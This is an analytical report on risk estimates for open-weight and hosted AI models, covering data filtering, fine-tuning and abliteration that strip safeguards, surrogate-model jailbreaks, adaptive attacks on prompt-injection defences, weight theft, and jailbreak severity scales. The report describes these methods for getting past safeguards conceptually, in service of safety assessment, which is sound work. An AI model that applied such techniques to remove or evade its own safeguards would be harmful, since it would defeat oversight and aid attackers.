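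An attacker can also supply the missing information in the request. The filtered models answered well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, made them much worse at this. But no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model much. That holds for a single fact, but less so for a long project in which the model has to connect many sources.

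The experiment used small models and factual questions, so it doesn't show whether a much larger model could infer the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. Partial filtering may also be ineffective. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model's biology scores did not differ substantially from those of a similar model trained without the cut.

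#### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had seen the model's hacking ability rise with further training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in two stages of training, removed that material from both and kept general coding tasks. It then compared the filtered model with an unfiltered version on tasks that required taking control of software such as the Linux kernel through recently disclosed flaws.

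| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |

Training raised the score by 57.2 points, and the removal lowered it by 9.5, about a sixth of the gain. Each model had three attempts at each task. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the released model would succeed on 42% of single attempts and solve 94% of tasks with five, more than the unfiltered version solved with three. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than this, but an attacker with the weights can make as many as they can pay for.

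Hacking knowledge is probably harder to filter out of training data than biology knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. But finding and exploiting a software flaw draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

The accounts of the release by Maier, by Constantin and in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) don't mention a test of hostile fine-tuning. The 81.0% score therefore describes the model as released, but a safety case would need the score after someone had trained it on security material again. Since the unfiltered version scored 90.5%, the developer should assume that a capable attacker could reach at least that score. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, which few developers have done, but the result doesn't support an inability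 case.

### Safeguards that resist tampering

Other developers leave the knowledge in the model and try to make the safeguards hard to remove, with poor results. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning could remove the safeguards from a DeepSeek model and from the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune. Researchers had shown the same for GPT-4 more than a year earlier.

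Defences built against fine-tuning can fail against simpler attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examines prefilling and abliteration, which edits a model to suppress refusals. Neither needs gradients, and an attacker would probably try both before paying for training. A defence that blocks retraining but leaves the harmful knowledge in place remains vulnerable to them. The paper proposes a training method that makes abliteration and fine-tuning less successful, but warns that developers should test against both kinds of attack.

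Safeguards can also disappear by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary encyclopedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the effect of data filtering didn't change. A company that adapted an open model to its own documents could remove a safeguard like circuit breaking without knowing it.

Developers have had trouble comparing these defences because researchers test them with different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of nine attacks, including fine-tuning on harmless data, and applies them to 21 open models. A standard test makes it harder for a developer to choose only the attacks its model survives. But it can't cover attacks that people invent after the release, when the developer can no longer update the defences in copies that others already have.

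Tamper resistance should lower an uplift estimate by less than an equally costly barrier to evasion on a hosted system, because one attacker can remove the safeguards and share the altered model. If 1,000 attackers must each spend $10,000, most novices will give up, but if one of them can spend it and share the result, the other 999 pay nothing. The developer therefore has to compare the cost of tampering with the budget of the most determined person likely to publish an altered copy, who may be a hobbyist who objects to refusals and has no wish to hurt anyone.

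### Do comparable models make the release harmless?

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what people could already do with other models and tools. If an equally capable open model is already available, a second one adds little risk. OpenAI used this argument to support releasing gpt-oss, because on most biology tests some other open model scored at or near its level. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so the comparison probably overstated how much it added.

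The argument is sound if the developer picks the right baseline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing a release with both existing tools and closed models, and finds that most evaluations still don't do so systematically. Closed models are the more doubtful baseline because they come with safeguards. Moonshot nevertheless defended its release partly by arguing that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the US models in the K3 comparison ran with their system-level safeguards off, whereas the public gets them with those safeguards on.

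In the worked example, suppose the best hosted model gives novices a 10% chance of success once they have their 60 answers, and its safeguards take 40 days to evade. An open model with no effective safeguards then appears.

| Model the novice uses | Chance of success with all 60 answers | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, 40 days to evade | 10% | 0.37 |
| Open, equally useful | 10% | 0.72 |
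| Open, a fifth less useful | 8% | 0.57 |
| Open, half as useful | 5% | 0.36 |

The open model adds risk if it is at least slightly more than half as useful as the hosted one. A model a fifth less capable than the leading models would raise expected successes by more than half, but a developer that compared only capability would conclude that it added nothing.

K3.1 Pro looks better when the baseline is other open models, since DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored higher on Moonshot's own test. But every developer can make this argument by pointing to the model released before its own. Suppose each of ten releases raises the novice's chance of success by one percentage point. Each adds 0.07 expected successes per year, which might be acceptable under a threshold of 0.1, but together they add 0.72. Wallace and colleagues warn about this kind of gradual increase and recommend considering absolute risk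 as well. A developer could also measure every release against a baseline from a fixed date, so that the total includes earlier increases.

A developer can't defend publishing the weights of a field-leading model by arguing that they add little risk beyond that of models already available. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 84.5% on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, just above Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%, in Z.ai's own testing. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk.

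### Can society's defences absorb the harm?

A developer might accept that the model will help some attackers and argue that vaccines, software updates or law enforcement will limit the damage. In the uplift model, these defences lower either D, the damage from a successful attempt, or the chance of success. Neither depends on the attacker's access, so in principle the defences work as well against attackers who have the weights as against those who use a hosted model.

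Security patches help more when defenders have time to install them before the weights are published. For example, a developer might offer a model only through its own service for 90 days before publishing the weights. If a flaw is disclosed at the start of that period and defenders fix half of the remaining vulnerable computers every 30 days, an eighth of the computers will still be vulnerable at publication. A delay like Z.ai's could therefore help a lot against known flaws, but it helps much less against flaws that attackers later discover using the model.

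Biological defences are slower, since producing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach OpenAI's High level, so they call for more investment in society's resilience. That is a good reason to build defences, but a safety case can count only those that already exist. The developer also depends on governments and other companies to maintain these defences, and can't take the model back if they don't.

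### The case for openness

Open weights let outsiders check what a developer says. The US and British testers could run only some of their evaluations on K3 because of how it was hosted, according to TechInformed. The security company Irregular ran its own copy through three sets of tests, from short technical tasks to open-ended research on real targets, as it describes in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Most of the studies of transfer and prefilling also relied on open models, and O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could examine what filtering does inside them.

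Vetted researchers could get some of this through special access to closed models, but the developer would choose who gets that access and could withdraw it. However, tests that begin after publication can't inform the decision to publish. A developer could get much of the benefit by giving the weights to several outside groups beforehand, under strict security.

Defenders also benefit from open models. Moonshot argues that these models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Programmes such as Project Glasswing offer closed models for similar work, but only to organisations the developer accepts. Only this defensive benefit belongs in the uplift estimate, because it reduces the number or severity of successful attacks. It doesn't necessarily cancel the added risk, because the organisations with the oldest software may also be the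 slowest to use the model.

Publishing weights also allows customisation, privacy and a wider distribution of power, but these benefits don't make an attack less likely. A government or developer may decide that they justify some extra risk. It should weigh them openly against the estimated harm, rather than lower the estimate to account for them.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) favours a balance of open and closed development. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release tied to testable safety criteria, with no release for a model that can't meet them. Tiers fit the evidence better than a general rule for or against openness. Both gpt-oss and K3.1 Pro are open models, but the inability argument was fairly strong for gpt-oss in 2025 and would be weak for K3.1 Pro's hacking skills.

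### When someone else hosts the model

Many people use open models by sending queries to a company that hosts a copy. They have only query access, but the original developer's classifiers and bans don't apply to them. The host may or may not add its own safeguards.

In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested K3 on Moonshot's service with the provider's filter running, and on another company's copy of the official weights without that filter. Reasoning was on in the first setting and off in the second, so the comparison can't isolate the filter's effect. A developer could isolate it by changing only the filter.

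Once the weights are public, "query access" is too vague to describe an attacker in a safety case, because attackers will pick the most permissive host. Suppose one host accepts prefilled answers and screens nothing. The developer should then assume that anyone who can open an account there needs only as much effort to evade safeguards as that host requires. Licence terms that require safeguards might help with reputable companies, but the developer would have to check that hosts follow them.

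### Theft as weight access with a probability

A closed model's safety case assumes that the weights stay with the developer. If s is the probability that someone steals and spreads them, the expected risk is

R = (1 − s) × R(hosted) + s × R(weights)

where R(hosted) is the risk with the safeguards in place and R(weights) is the risk once anyone can run the model. The table uses 0.72 successes per year for R(weights) and assumes that the theft happens at the start of the year.

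| Safeguards on the hosted model | No theft | s = 1% | s = 5% | s = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days to evade | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 173 days to evade | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

A developer's safety case depends more on keeping the weights secure as its safeguards against jailbreaks improve. A 5% chance of theft raises the risk by about a twentieth with the weaker safeguards, but by more than four fifths with the stronger ones.

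*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers the security should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations |

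Developers have promised less than the top security level. When Anthropic introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers from the threats it claimed to stop. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended roughly level 2 security for models that could greatly help with biological weapons, and higher levels for models that could speed up AI research itself. A safety case that relies on either commitment can't set s to zero. It has to estimate the chance of theft by attackers the commitment doesn't cover and describe what they would do with the weights.

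A state that steals a model may keep the weights secret, in which case novices gain nothing and the table overstates the risk from them. But the state could retrain the model with resources similar to or greater than those Wallace and colleagues imagined, so the developer would need a separate estimate for the state's own use of the weights.

The size of the weight files gives defenders some time. At a gigabit per second, 1.4 terabytes would leave a data centre in about three hours. At ten megabits per second, the transfer would take 13 days, which gives the developer a much better chance of noticing. Anthropic's 2025 measures included such limits on outgoing data. The limits don't stop someone from carrying out a storage device, so physical security and staff checks matter too.

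Closed models also run on other companies' clouds, and each copy of the weights is another target. If three hosts each have an independent 2% chance of having the weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 5.9%. Even a developer with excellent security would therefore need evidence about the security of every host.

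## How do existing rating schemes and rules treat the access an attack needs?

Developers can draw on fields that already rate attacks when deciding how seriously to take a jailbreak. Evaluators who certify smartcards and other products score how hard an attack is to carry out, and companies that patch software score how severe a flaw is. In 2026, Anthropic drafted a scale for jailbreaks. The same attack can be too difficult to count under one of these schemes and serious under another because they treat access so differently.

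### Common Criteria points

Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of computer products. Its evaluators rate an attack by its "attack potential", the total of what an attacker needs to carry it out. They calculate this by adding up points for five factors listed in their manual, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022).

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two to six months, and 19 for longer |
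| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several different fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical |
| Window of opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult |
| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for bespoke, 9 for several bespoke kinds |

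A manufacturer chooses one of five levels of vulnerability testing, and the product fails if an attack whose total falls within that level's range succeeds.

| Total | Attack potential needed | Levels the product fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | All five |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | 5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | None |

Evaluations give little weight to attacks above the chosen level. *Scheme Note 22*, from the Swedish certification body FMV, explains that an evaluation at level 2 would not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. The evaluator has to report remaining weaknesses only if they fall in Enhanced-Basic, the band just above the chosen level.

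Access affects two of the factors. Knowledge of the product covers secrets such as design documents, and a model's weights would probably count as "critical", worth 11 points. The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs the product and how many samples they use up. Access is "easy" if the attack takes less than a day and fewer than ten samples, "moderate" if it takes less than a month and fewer than a hundred, and "difficult" beyond that. A hardware attacker may destroy a chip with each failed attempt, much as a jailbreaker may lose an account. If an account counts as a sample, an attack that uses 100 accounts would get the full 10 points, the same as the 6,600 accounts in the earlier example of bans.

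The manual's worked example is a query attack. A user picks a pass number of at least four digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 7654, which leaves 5,026 possibilities at worst. The terminal allows about one guess a minute, so an attacker needs about 42 hours on average. The manual gives this attack one point and describes it as too easy to rate, although its table puts every total from 0 to 9 in the Basic band.

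If the terminal allowed one guess every 20 minutes, the search would take 35 days. That scores 7 for time and 10 for a difficult window, and the total of 17 is Moderate. A limit on queries can therefore move an attack up two bands. An attacker with a surrogate avoids most of this effect. According to the manual, some attacks take considerable effort offline but need only brief access to the product. The window score reflects only that access.

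Common Criteria cautions that the point values are not mathematically proven, and that weaknesses that each look hard to exploit may be easier to exploit together. The manual also leaves motivation out of the points because it is hard to turn into a probability of attack. The total therefore measures what an attack requires, and a developer would still need to estimate separately how many people would attempt it.

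### Finding an attack and using it

The general table gives each factor one value for finding and using an attack together. The method for smartcards gives two, and slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure devices, compare them:

| Factor | General method | Smartcards: finding | Smartcards: using |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 19 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 10 |
| Expertise | 0 to 8 | 0 to 7 | 0 to 6 |
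| Knowledge of the product | 0 to 11 | 0 to 9 | 0 to 5 |

More than four months of work adds 6 points if it is needed once to find the attack, and 10 if it is needed for every use. This makes sense, since work that each new attacker has to repeat protects a product better than work that one person can do for everybody. But expertise and knowledge can add more points when they are needed to find the attack than when they are needed to use it.

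Smartcard evaluators have also had to decide how to treat their own privileged access. A guide to rating attacks from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists access to the product as a separate factor. It also covers how to calculate attack potential when evaluators use "open samples", which have known secrets. An AI developer needs a similar rule for a red team that works with the model's weights or on accounts exempt from bans.

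Some of the difficulties GlobalPlatform lists in moving from smartcards to connected devices also apply to hosted models. Remote attacks matter much more than physical ones, and an attack that scales to many devices is catastrophic. But manufacturers can patch connected devices regularly, which they often can't do with smartcards.

### Access in CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, gives a software flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. The current specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, is version 4.0, and FIRST is a US nonprofit that supports security response teams. Two of the metrics describe access directly. *Anatomy of a CVSS v4.0 Vector String* explains their values in plain terms:

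| Metric | Value | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | An internet connection |
| | Adjacent | A place on the same local network |
| | Local | The ability to run commands on the machine |
| | Physical | The device in their hands |
| Privileges Required | None | No login |
| | Low | An ordinary user's account |
| | High | An administrator's account |

CVSS's Attack Vector and Privileges Required metrics describe the access needed to exploit a flaw, and CVSS has no metric for the access the discoverer had. If a researcher finds a flaw by reading confidential source code for a year, and anyone on the internet can then exploit it without logging in, Attack Vector is Network and Privileges Required is None. A safety case that rates attacks the same way would not dismiss one as "white-box" because of how someone found it.

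But the categories are too coarse for hosted AI models. An attacker who uses a chat window, one who reads logprobs and one who fine-tunes a copy through an API all have a network connection and an ordinary account, so all three are rated Network and Low. A separate metric, Attack Requirements, records whether an attack depends on particular conditions in the target system. A developer could use it to mark a jailbreak that requires an API that accepts prefilled answers, but the metric has only two values, None and Present.

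CVSS covers the access an attack needs in its base metrics, which stay constant over time, and puts changing circumstances in separate threat metrics. Finite State's *CVSSMetricV4*, a reference page for programmers, lists the relevant threat values as "Unreported", "Proof-of-Concept" and "Attacked". Publishing an attack can therefore change the full score without changing the base score.

Many organisations use only the base score. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, warned before version 4.0 came out that the base score measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. Adding the threat metrics and the details of the organisation's own environment gives a much closer measure of risk.

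### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that developers and governments had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. When Anthropic restored access, it said it was working on a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and pointed to CVSS as the equivalent for software flaws. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), which has five levels, from Informational (CJS-0) through Low, Medium and High to Critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

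| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes an attacker far beyond other available tools |
| Breadth of capability gain | The same technique works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Someone who knows the technique needs little effort or skill to use it |
| Discoverability | An attacker can easily obtain the technique |

The developer adds up the four scores to get a starting level, which it can then raise but not lower. It can raise the level if the calculation seems to understate the danger, for example because the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or because no fix is likely soon.

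If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated Informational, however easy it is to use. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could do it. The same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain today because every scanner detects the flaw.

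The scheme has no axis for access, but two of its axes nearly separate finding an attack from using it. Discoverability covers obtaining the technique, and ease of weaponization covers using it once the attacker has it. A jailbreak found with a surrogate's weights can therefore score zero on discoverability and the maximum on ease, a difference that a single label such as "white-box" would hide.

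Neither axis covers the permission an attacker needs, though. Ease of weaponization measures effort and skill with language models. Suppose one jailbreak works from any free account, and another works only on a service for vetted companies. If both are equally simple to use and equally well known, the draft gives them the same score on all four axes, even though far fewer people could use the second. A developer can't lower the resulting level to correct for this, but it could raise the level of a jailbreak that works everywhere.

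Discoverability also mixes the difficulty of finding a technique with the difficulty of getting it from someone who already has it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the middle of this axis as a technique that standard red-team effort can find. A jailbreak scores zero if it takes months of specialist work to find, or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. But a criminal group might do that work and then sell the technique for a few hundred dollars, which would make it very easy to buy even though it is still hard to rediscover. A developer using the scale should score whichever route is easier.

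The scale's score for capability gain also depends on who chooses the comparison. Amazon researchers found the bypass that led the US government to act against Fable 5. Anthropic tested eight other models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the one exploit demonstration obtained through the bypass. On those results, the bypass would probably score at or near zero for capability gain. That score may well be right, but Anthropic, whose model the government restricted, drafted the scale, ran the comparison and argued that the finding was minor. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises the same concern about a standard maintained by the companies it rates, and favors one run by an independent body such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit. The newsletter's author and a representative of Anthropic are both founding members of OWASP's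 own scoring project.

### One attack under all three schemes

Suppose an expert spends five months working with an open-weight surrogate on rented chips and develops a jailbreak that works for most hacking requests on a more capable hosted model. Confirming that it transfers takes one afternoon and three ordinary accounts. Nobody else knows about the jailbreak yet, but the finished text works for any customer, usually on the first try, and the help it unlocks would speed up even a professional hacker.

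Under Common Criteria, publication changes the points like this:

| Factor | Private | Public | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 15 | 0 | Copying the text takes minutes, and the search took five months |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 | A layman can paste it |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 | The expert used only public information |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 | Both need brief use of a few accounts at most |
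| Equipment | 4 | 0 | The user needs no rented chips |
| Total | 26 | 1 | |

The private attack is rated Beyond High, so it would not cause a product to fail at any of the five levels. Once public, it would cause a product to fail at all of them, even though the jailbreak and the model are the same. A developer that relied on the first score would therefore be relying on the expert to keep the attack private.

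The surrogate's weights add nothing to the 26 points, because anyone can download them. If the expert had needed the hosted model's own weights, the total would have been 37. In either case, someone who later obtained the text could use it just as easily. Smartcard evaluators score use separately, which would have shown this from the start. On their scale, use by a layman with public information and less than a day's work would score 3 for time and nothing for expertise or knowledge, even before publication.

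CVSS has no good way to give this jailbreak an overall score, because its impact metrics describe damage to computer systems, and the jailbreak's victims would be whoever the hacker attacked next. Its access metrics are easier to apply. Attack Vector is Network and Privileges Required is Low both before and after publication, because the attacker always needs a connection and an ordinary account. Attack Complexity is debatable, since a jailbreak gets around security controls by definition but pasting this one takes no skill. Whichever value a developer chose, publication would change only the threat metric, from "Unreported" to "Proof-of-Concept". That metric would then change to "Attacked" once someone used the jailbreak.

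On the CJS scale, the attack scores 4, the maximum, for capability gain, and high for both breadth and ease of weaponization. Publication changes none of these scores, but it raises discoverability from zero to the maximum. Mitchell reports that Anthropic's examples of CJS-4 include a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, which closely matches the published version here. The private version has fewer points, so its calculated level may be lower. But it keeps all its points for capability, breadth and ease, so it still counts as a real problem on the scale while it is secret.

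| Scheme | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | 26 points: too hard to count | 1 point: fails every level |
| CVSS | Network, Low, Unreported | Network, Low, Proof-of-Concept or Attacked |
| CJS | High on three axes, zero on discoverability | High on all four axes |

For a safety case, CJS handles this example best, because the secrecy of the jailbreak affects only one part of the score. Common Criteria is more useful for describing what the search required, in units that a developer could compare with an attacker's resources. None of the three gives the probability that the jailbreak will leak or that someone else will find it. A developer would need that probability to get from the first column to an estimate of risk.

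In software security, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System uses more than 1,400 features to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days, according to Resilient Cyber. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would need records of which jailbreaks people found, how they found them and which ones criminals went on to use. Developers hold most of that information privately.

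The scores also depend on the date. If another company released an open-weight model that was just as good at hacking and had no effective safeguards, the jailbreak would no longer add any capability and its rating would fall to CJS-0. The Common Criteria points and the CVSS access metrics would not change, because neither depends on what other tools can do. A developer should therefore record the comparison models along with the score. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a low rating means the safeguards held or attackers had no need to break them.

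### What official guidance requires

Common Criteria lets a buyer compare two products because everyone uses the same levels. Guidance for AI safeguards leaves more to the developer. The AI Security Institute asks developers in its principles to state their assumptions about attackers. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, it expects that some developers will need stricter thresholds than others and that some will have to account for different threats. The Institute does not set a standard attacker or a minimum level of access for the paper's example safety case.

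This flexibility is reasonable while there is so little evidence, but two developers could both follow the advice and count quite different attacks. One might assume a novice who uses the chat window, and the other a novice who buys jailbreaks and has full API access. Their estimates would not be comparable, even if both reported how many days evasion takes. A developer could avoid much of the confusion by stating its assumed attacker's access, time, skill and equipment, separately for finding an attack and for using it.

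According to Resilient Cyber, the US federal cybersecurity agency CISA replaced deadlines for acting on software flaws based on CVSS severity scores with a decision framework in its directive BOD 26-04. Those scores left out whether anyone was exploiting a flaw, whether the affected system was exposed and whether attackers could automate the attack at scale. All three considerations apply to a jailbreak. A developer can check its logs for signs of use, list the products and hosts on which the jailbreak works, and test whether a program can run it without human help.

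Resilient Cyber objects that the CJS criteria don't distinguish a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot from the same jailbreak of a model that can act on a company's live systems. The draft's capability axis compares the model's help with that of other tools, but doesn't cover what a particular deployment lets the model do. A safety case therefore has to describe the model's access as well as the attacker's.

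Developers still mostly set their own rules about when to act on jailbreaks. Anthropic promises to begin preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, and gives the example of one that is already devastating power grids or banks. It also promises to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. These commitments barely address a severe jailbreak that one person has found and nobody has used, such as the private attack above when its discoverer has just finished testing it.

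## How much should an attack count if most attackers lack the access it needs?

Security researchers disagree about how seriously to take an attack that few people could carry out. Some think developers should count it in full, because secrets leak and attackers improve. Others would discount it, because real attackers usually have something easier to try. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the arguments for counting an attack are mostly about how to test a system, while those for discounting it are mostly about how much harm to expect.

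### The case for counting it in full

One argument for counting attacks that need rare access assumes that secrecy fails. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key, which users can change, has to stay secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies this principle to machine learning and tells testers to assume that the attacker knows how a defence works. It lets the defender keep a small secret if the secret is easy to replace after a leak and attackers can't extract it through queries. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) uses the same principle to argue for testing language models with full access to their weights.

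A model's weights are a poor secret by both standards. Replacing them takes new training, and the leaked copy keeps working. Attackers can also extract a small part of them through some APIs, as researchers showed by recovering the last layer of OpenAI's ada for $4. But cryptographers assume that the enemy lacks the key, and a developer can guard its weights like a key. So Kerckhoffs's principle is a good reason to assume that attackers know which safeguards a system has, but a weaker reason to assume that they already have the weights.

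*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it helps to keep a defence's design secret. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs a model twice, the second time with a substitute task that the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON flags an attack if the model tries to take the same action in both runs. An automated search beat MELON 76% of the time without knowing about the defence, and 95% with full details of it. Keeping the design secret therefore prevented only about a fifth of the successes.

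A related premise is that defences look strong until someone designs an attack for them. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, 2% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of the adapted ones. The search for adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four classifiers tested and 71% of the time against the fourth. The search had access to each classifier's confidence score, which a hosted system would normally hide, but human attackers in a competition also got past the classifiers many times.

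These results are a strong reason to distrust a test that replays known attacks. They don't show how much an attack should add to an estimate of risk, because Nasr and colleagues assumed a large computing budget and chose not to study how hard each defence was to break. The people writing a safety case need to know whether breaking the safeguards takes a day or three months.

The remaining premise is that attacks with more access expose weaknesses that those with less access miss. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B modified by "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge. They used five attacks that change only the model's input and six that tamper with its weights or internal activity. The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice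 test of that knowledge, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Unlearning method | Before any attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who used only input attacks would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed the knowledge. Tampering attacks recovered almost all of it, and those that retrained the model used at most 16 fine-tuning steps. The last method in the table resisted attack best, but its models often had difficulty writing fluently.

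### Why testers need more access than attackers

A red team has a few dozen people and a few weeks, while there may be thousands of attackers, who can keep trying for as long as the model is available. Giving the red team extra access helps make up the difference. Shah and colleagues suggest that a developer could also loosen its safeguards during the test, and keep the red team separate from the people who built the safeguards so that the two groups don't share blind spots.

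Casper and colleagues argue that testers with access to a model's weights find more problems, even when the public will only be able to query the model. With queries alone, a tester can't examine an input filter separately from the model behind it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that query attacks are competitive on language models and that people write some of the best ones. But gradient searches produce unintelligible strings that a person would be very unlikely to think of, so a red team without the weights could miss a whole class of attacks.

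Knowledge can be an advantage too. Clymer and colleagues describe three ways to run the test. In the most realistic, red-teamers don't know the right answer to a forbidden question and lose time for each wrong answer they submit, as a real novice would after acting on bad instructions. In the most cautious, they know the answer and only have to make the model give it. The example safety case uses a compromise, in which they don't know the answer but can submit guesses at a limited rate without penalty.

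Each advantage makes the measured evasion time shorter than a novice's. A developer can correct for this by testing in two stages. A team with the weights looks for attacks, and then a team with only an attacker's access measures how long it takes to find and use something similar. The second stage matters because query tests accurately reflect how the deployed system behaves, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out.

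### When success with weights limits success with queries

Anyone who has the weights can also send the model requests. If Q is the set of attacks possible with queries and W the set possible with weights, Q lies inside W, so

best success rate in Q ≤ best success rate in W

If the best attack that uses a model's weights fails, every attack that uses only queries fails too. This is why Carlini and colleagues write in their 2019 guide that robustness to attackers with full access implies robustness to attackers with less, but not the reverse.

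The inequality compares the best attacks that exist, but a tester knows only the best ones they found. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes defences for image classifiers that looked strong because they made gradients useless to an attacker, which caused the usual gradient attacks to fail. Other methods got around seven of the nine defences studied. Language models pose a similar problem, because gradients describe small, smooth changes and changing a word is a jump. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on text unreliable. On a subset of their tests, human attackers collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A failed gradient attack is therefore poor evidence that people with a chat window would fail.

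Fine-tuning gives a better limit. Che and colleagues found that the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. They then tried an attack from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team had never seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60. Because of the five exceptions, a developer can't treat the result of a short fine-tuning run as a guaranteed limit. All 65 models came from one base model, and 64 of them were snapshots taken at eight points during training with each of eight methods, so exceptions could be much more or less common among other models.

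Tests that give the attacker the model's weights and tests that allow only queries also have to use the same requests and the same definition of success. The tests with weights have to include anything the hosted system adds that could help an attacker, because a model that looks safe alone may not be safe once it can read web pages or accept a conversation history written by the user.

A high success rate with access to the weights is much less informative than a low one. Fine-tuning removes refusals from almost any model, so the upper bound it gives for attackers without the weights is often close to 100%, however good the hosted system's safeguards are. The exception is an attack whose final product is text, because the developer can paste that text into the hosted system and measure the result directly.

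### The case for discounting it

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers choose the easiest method that works. They found no case involving gradients in a public database of AI incidents. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and the researchers found that some of the others used tricks known for decades.

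This is fair evidence that simple methods are common, but it can't rule out sophisticated ones. An attacker who had optimised a page against the detector would want a confident "safe" verdict, and a page that got one would not have been among the 9,000. The paper's answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)".

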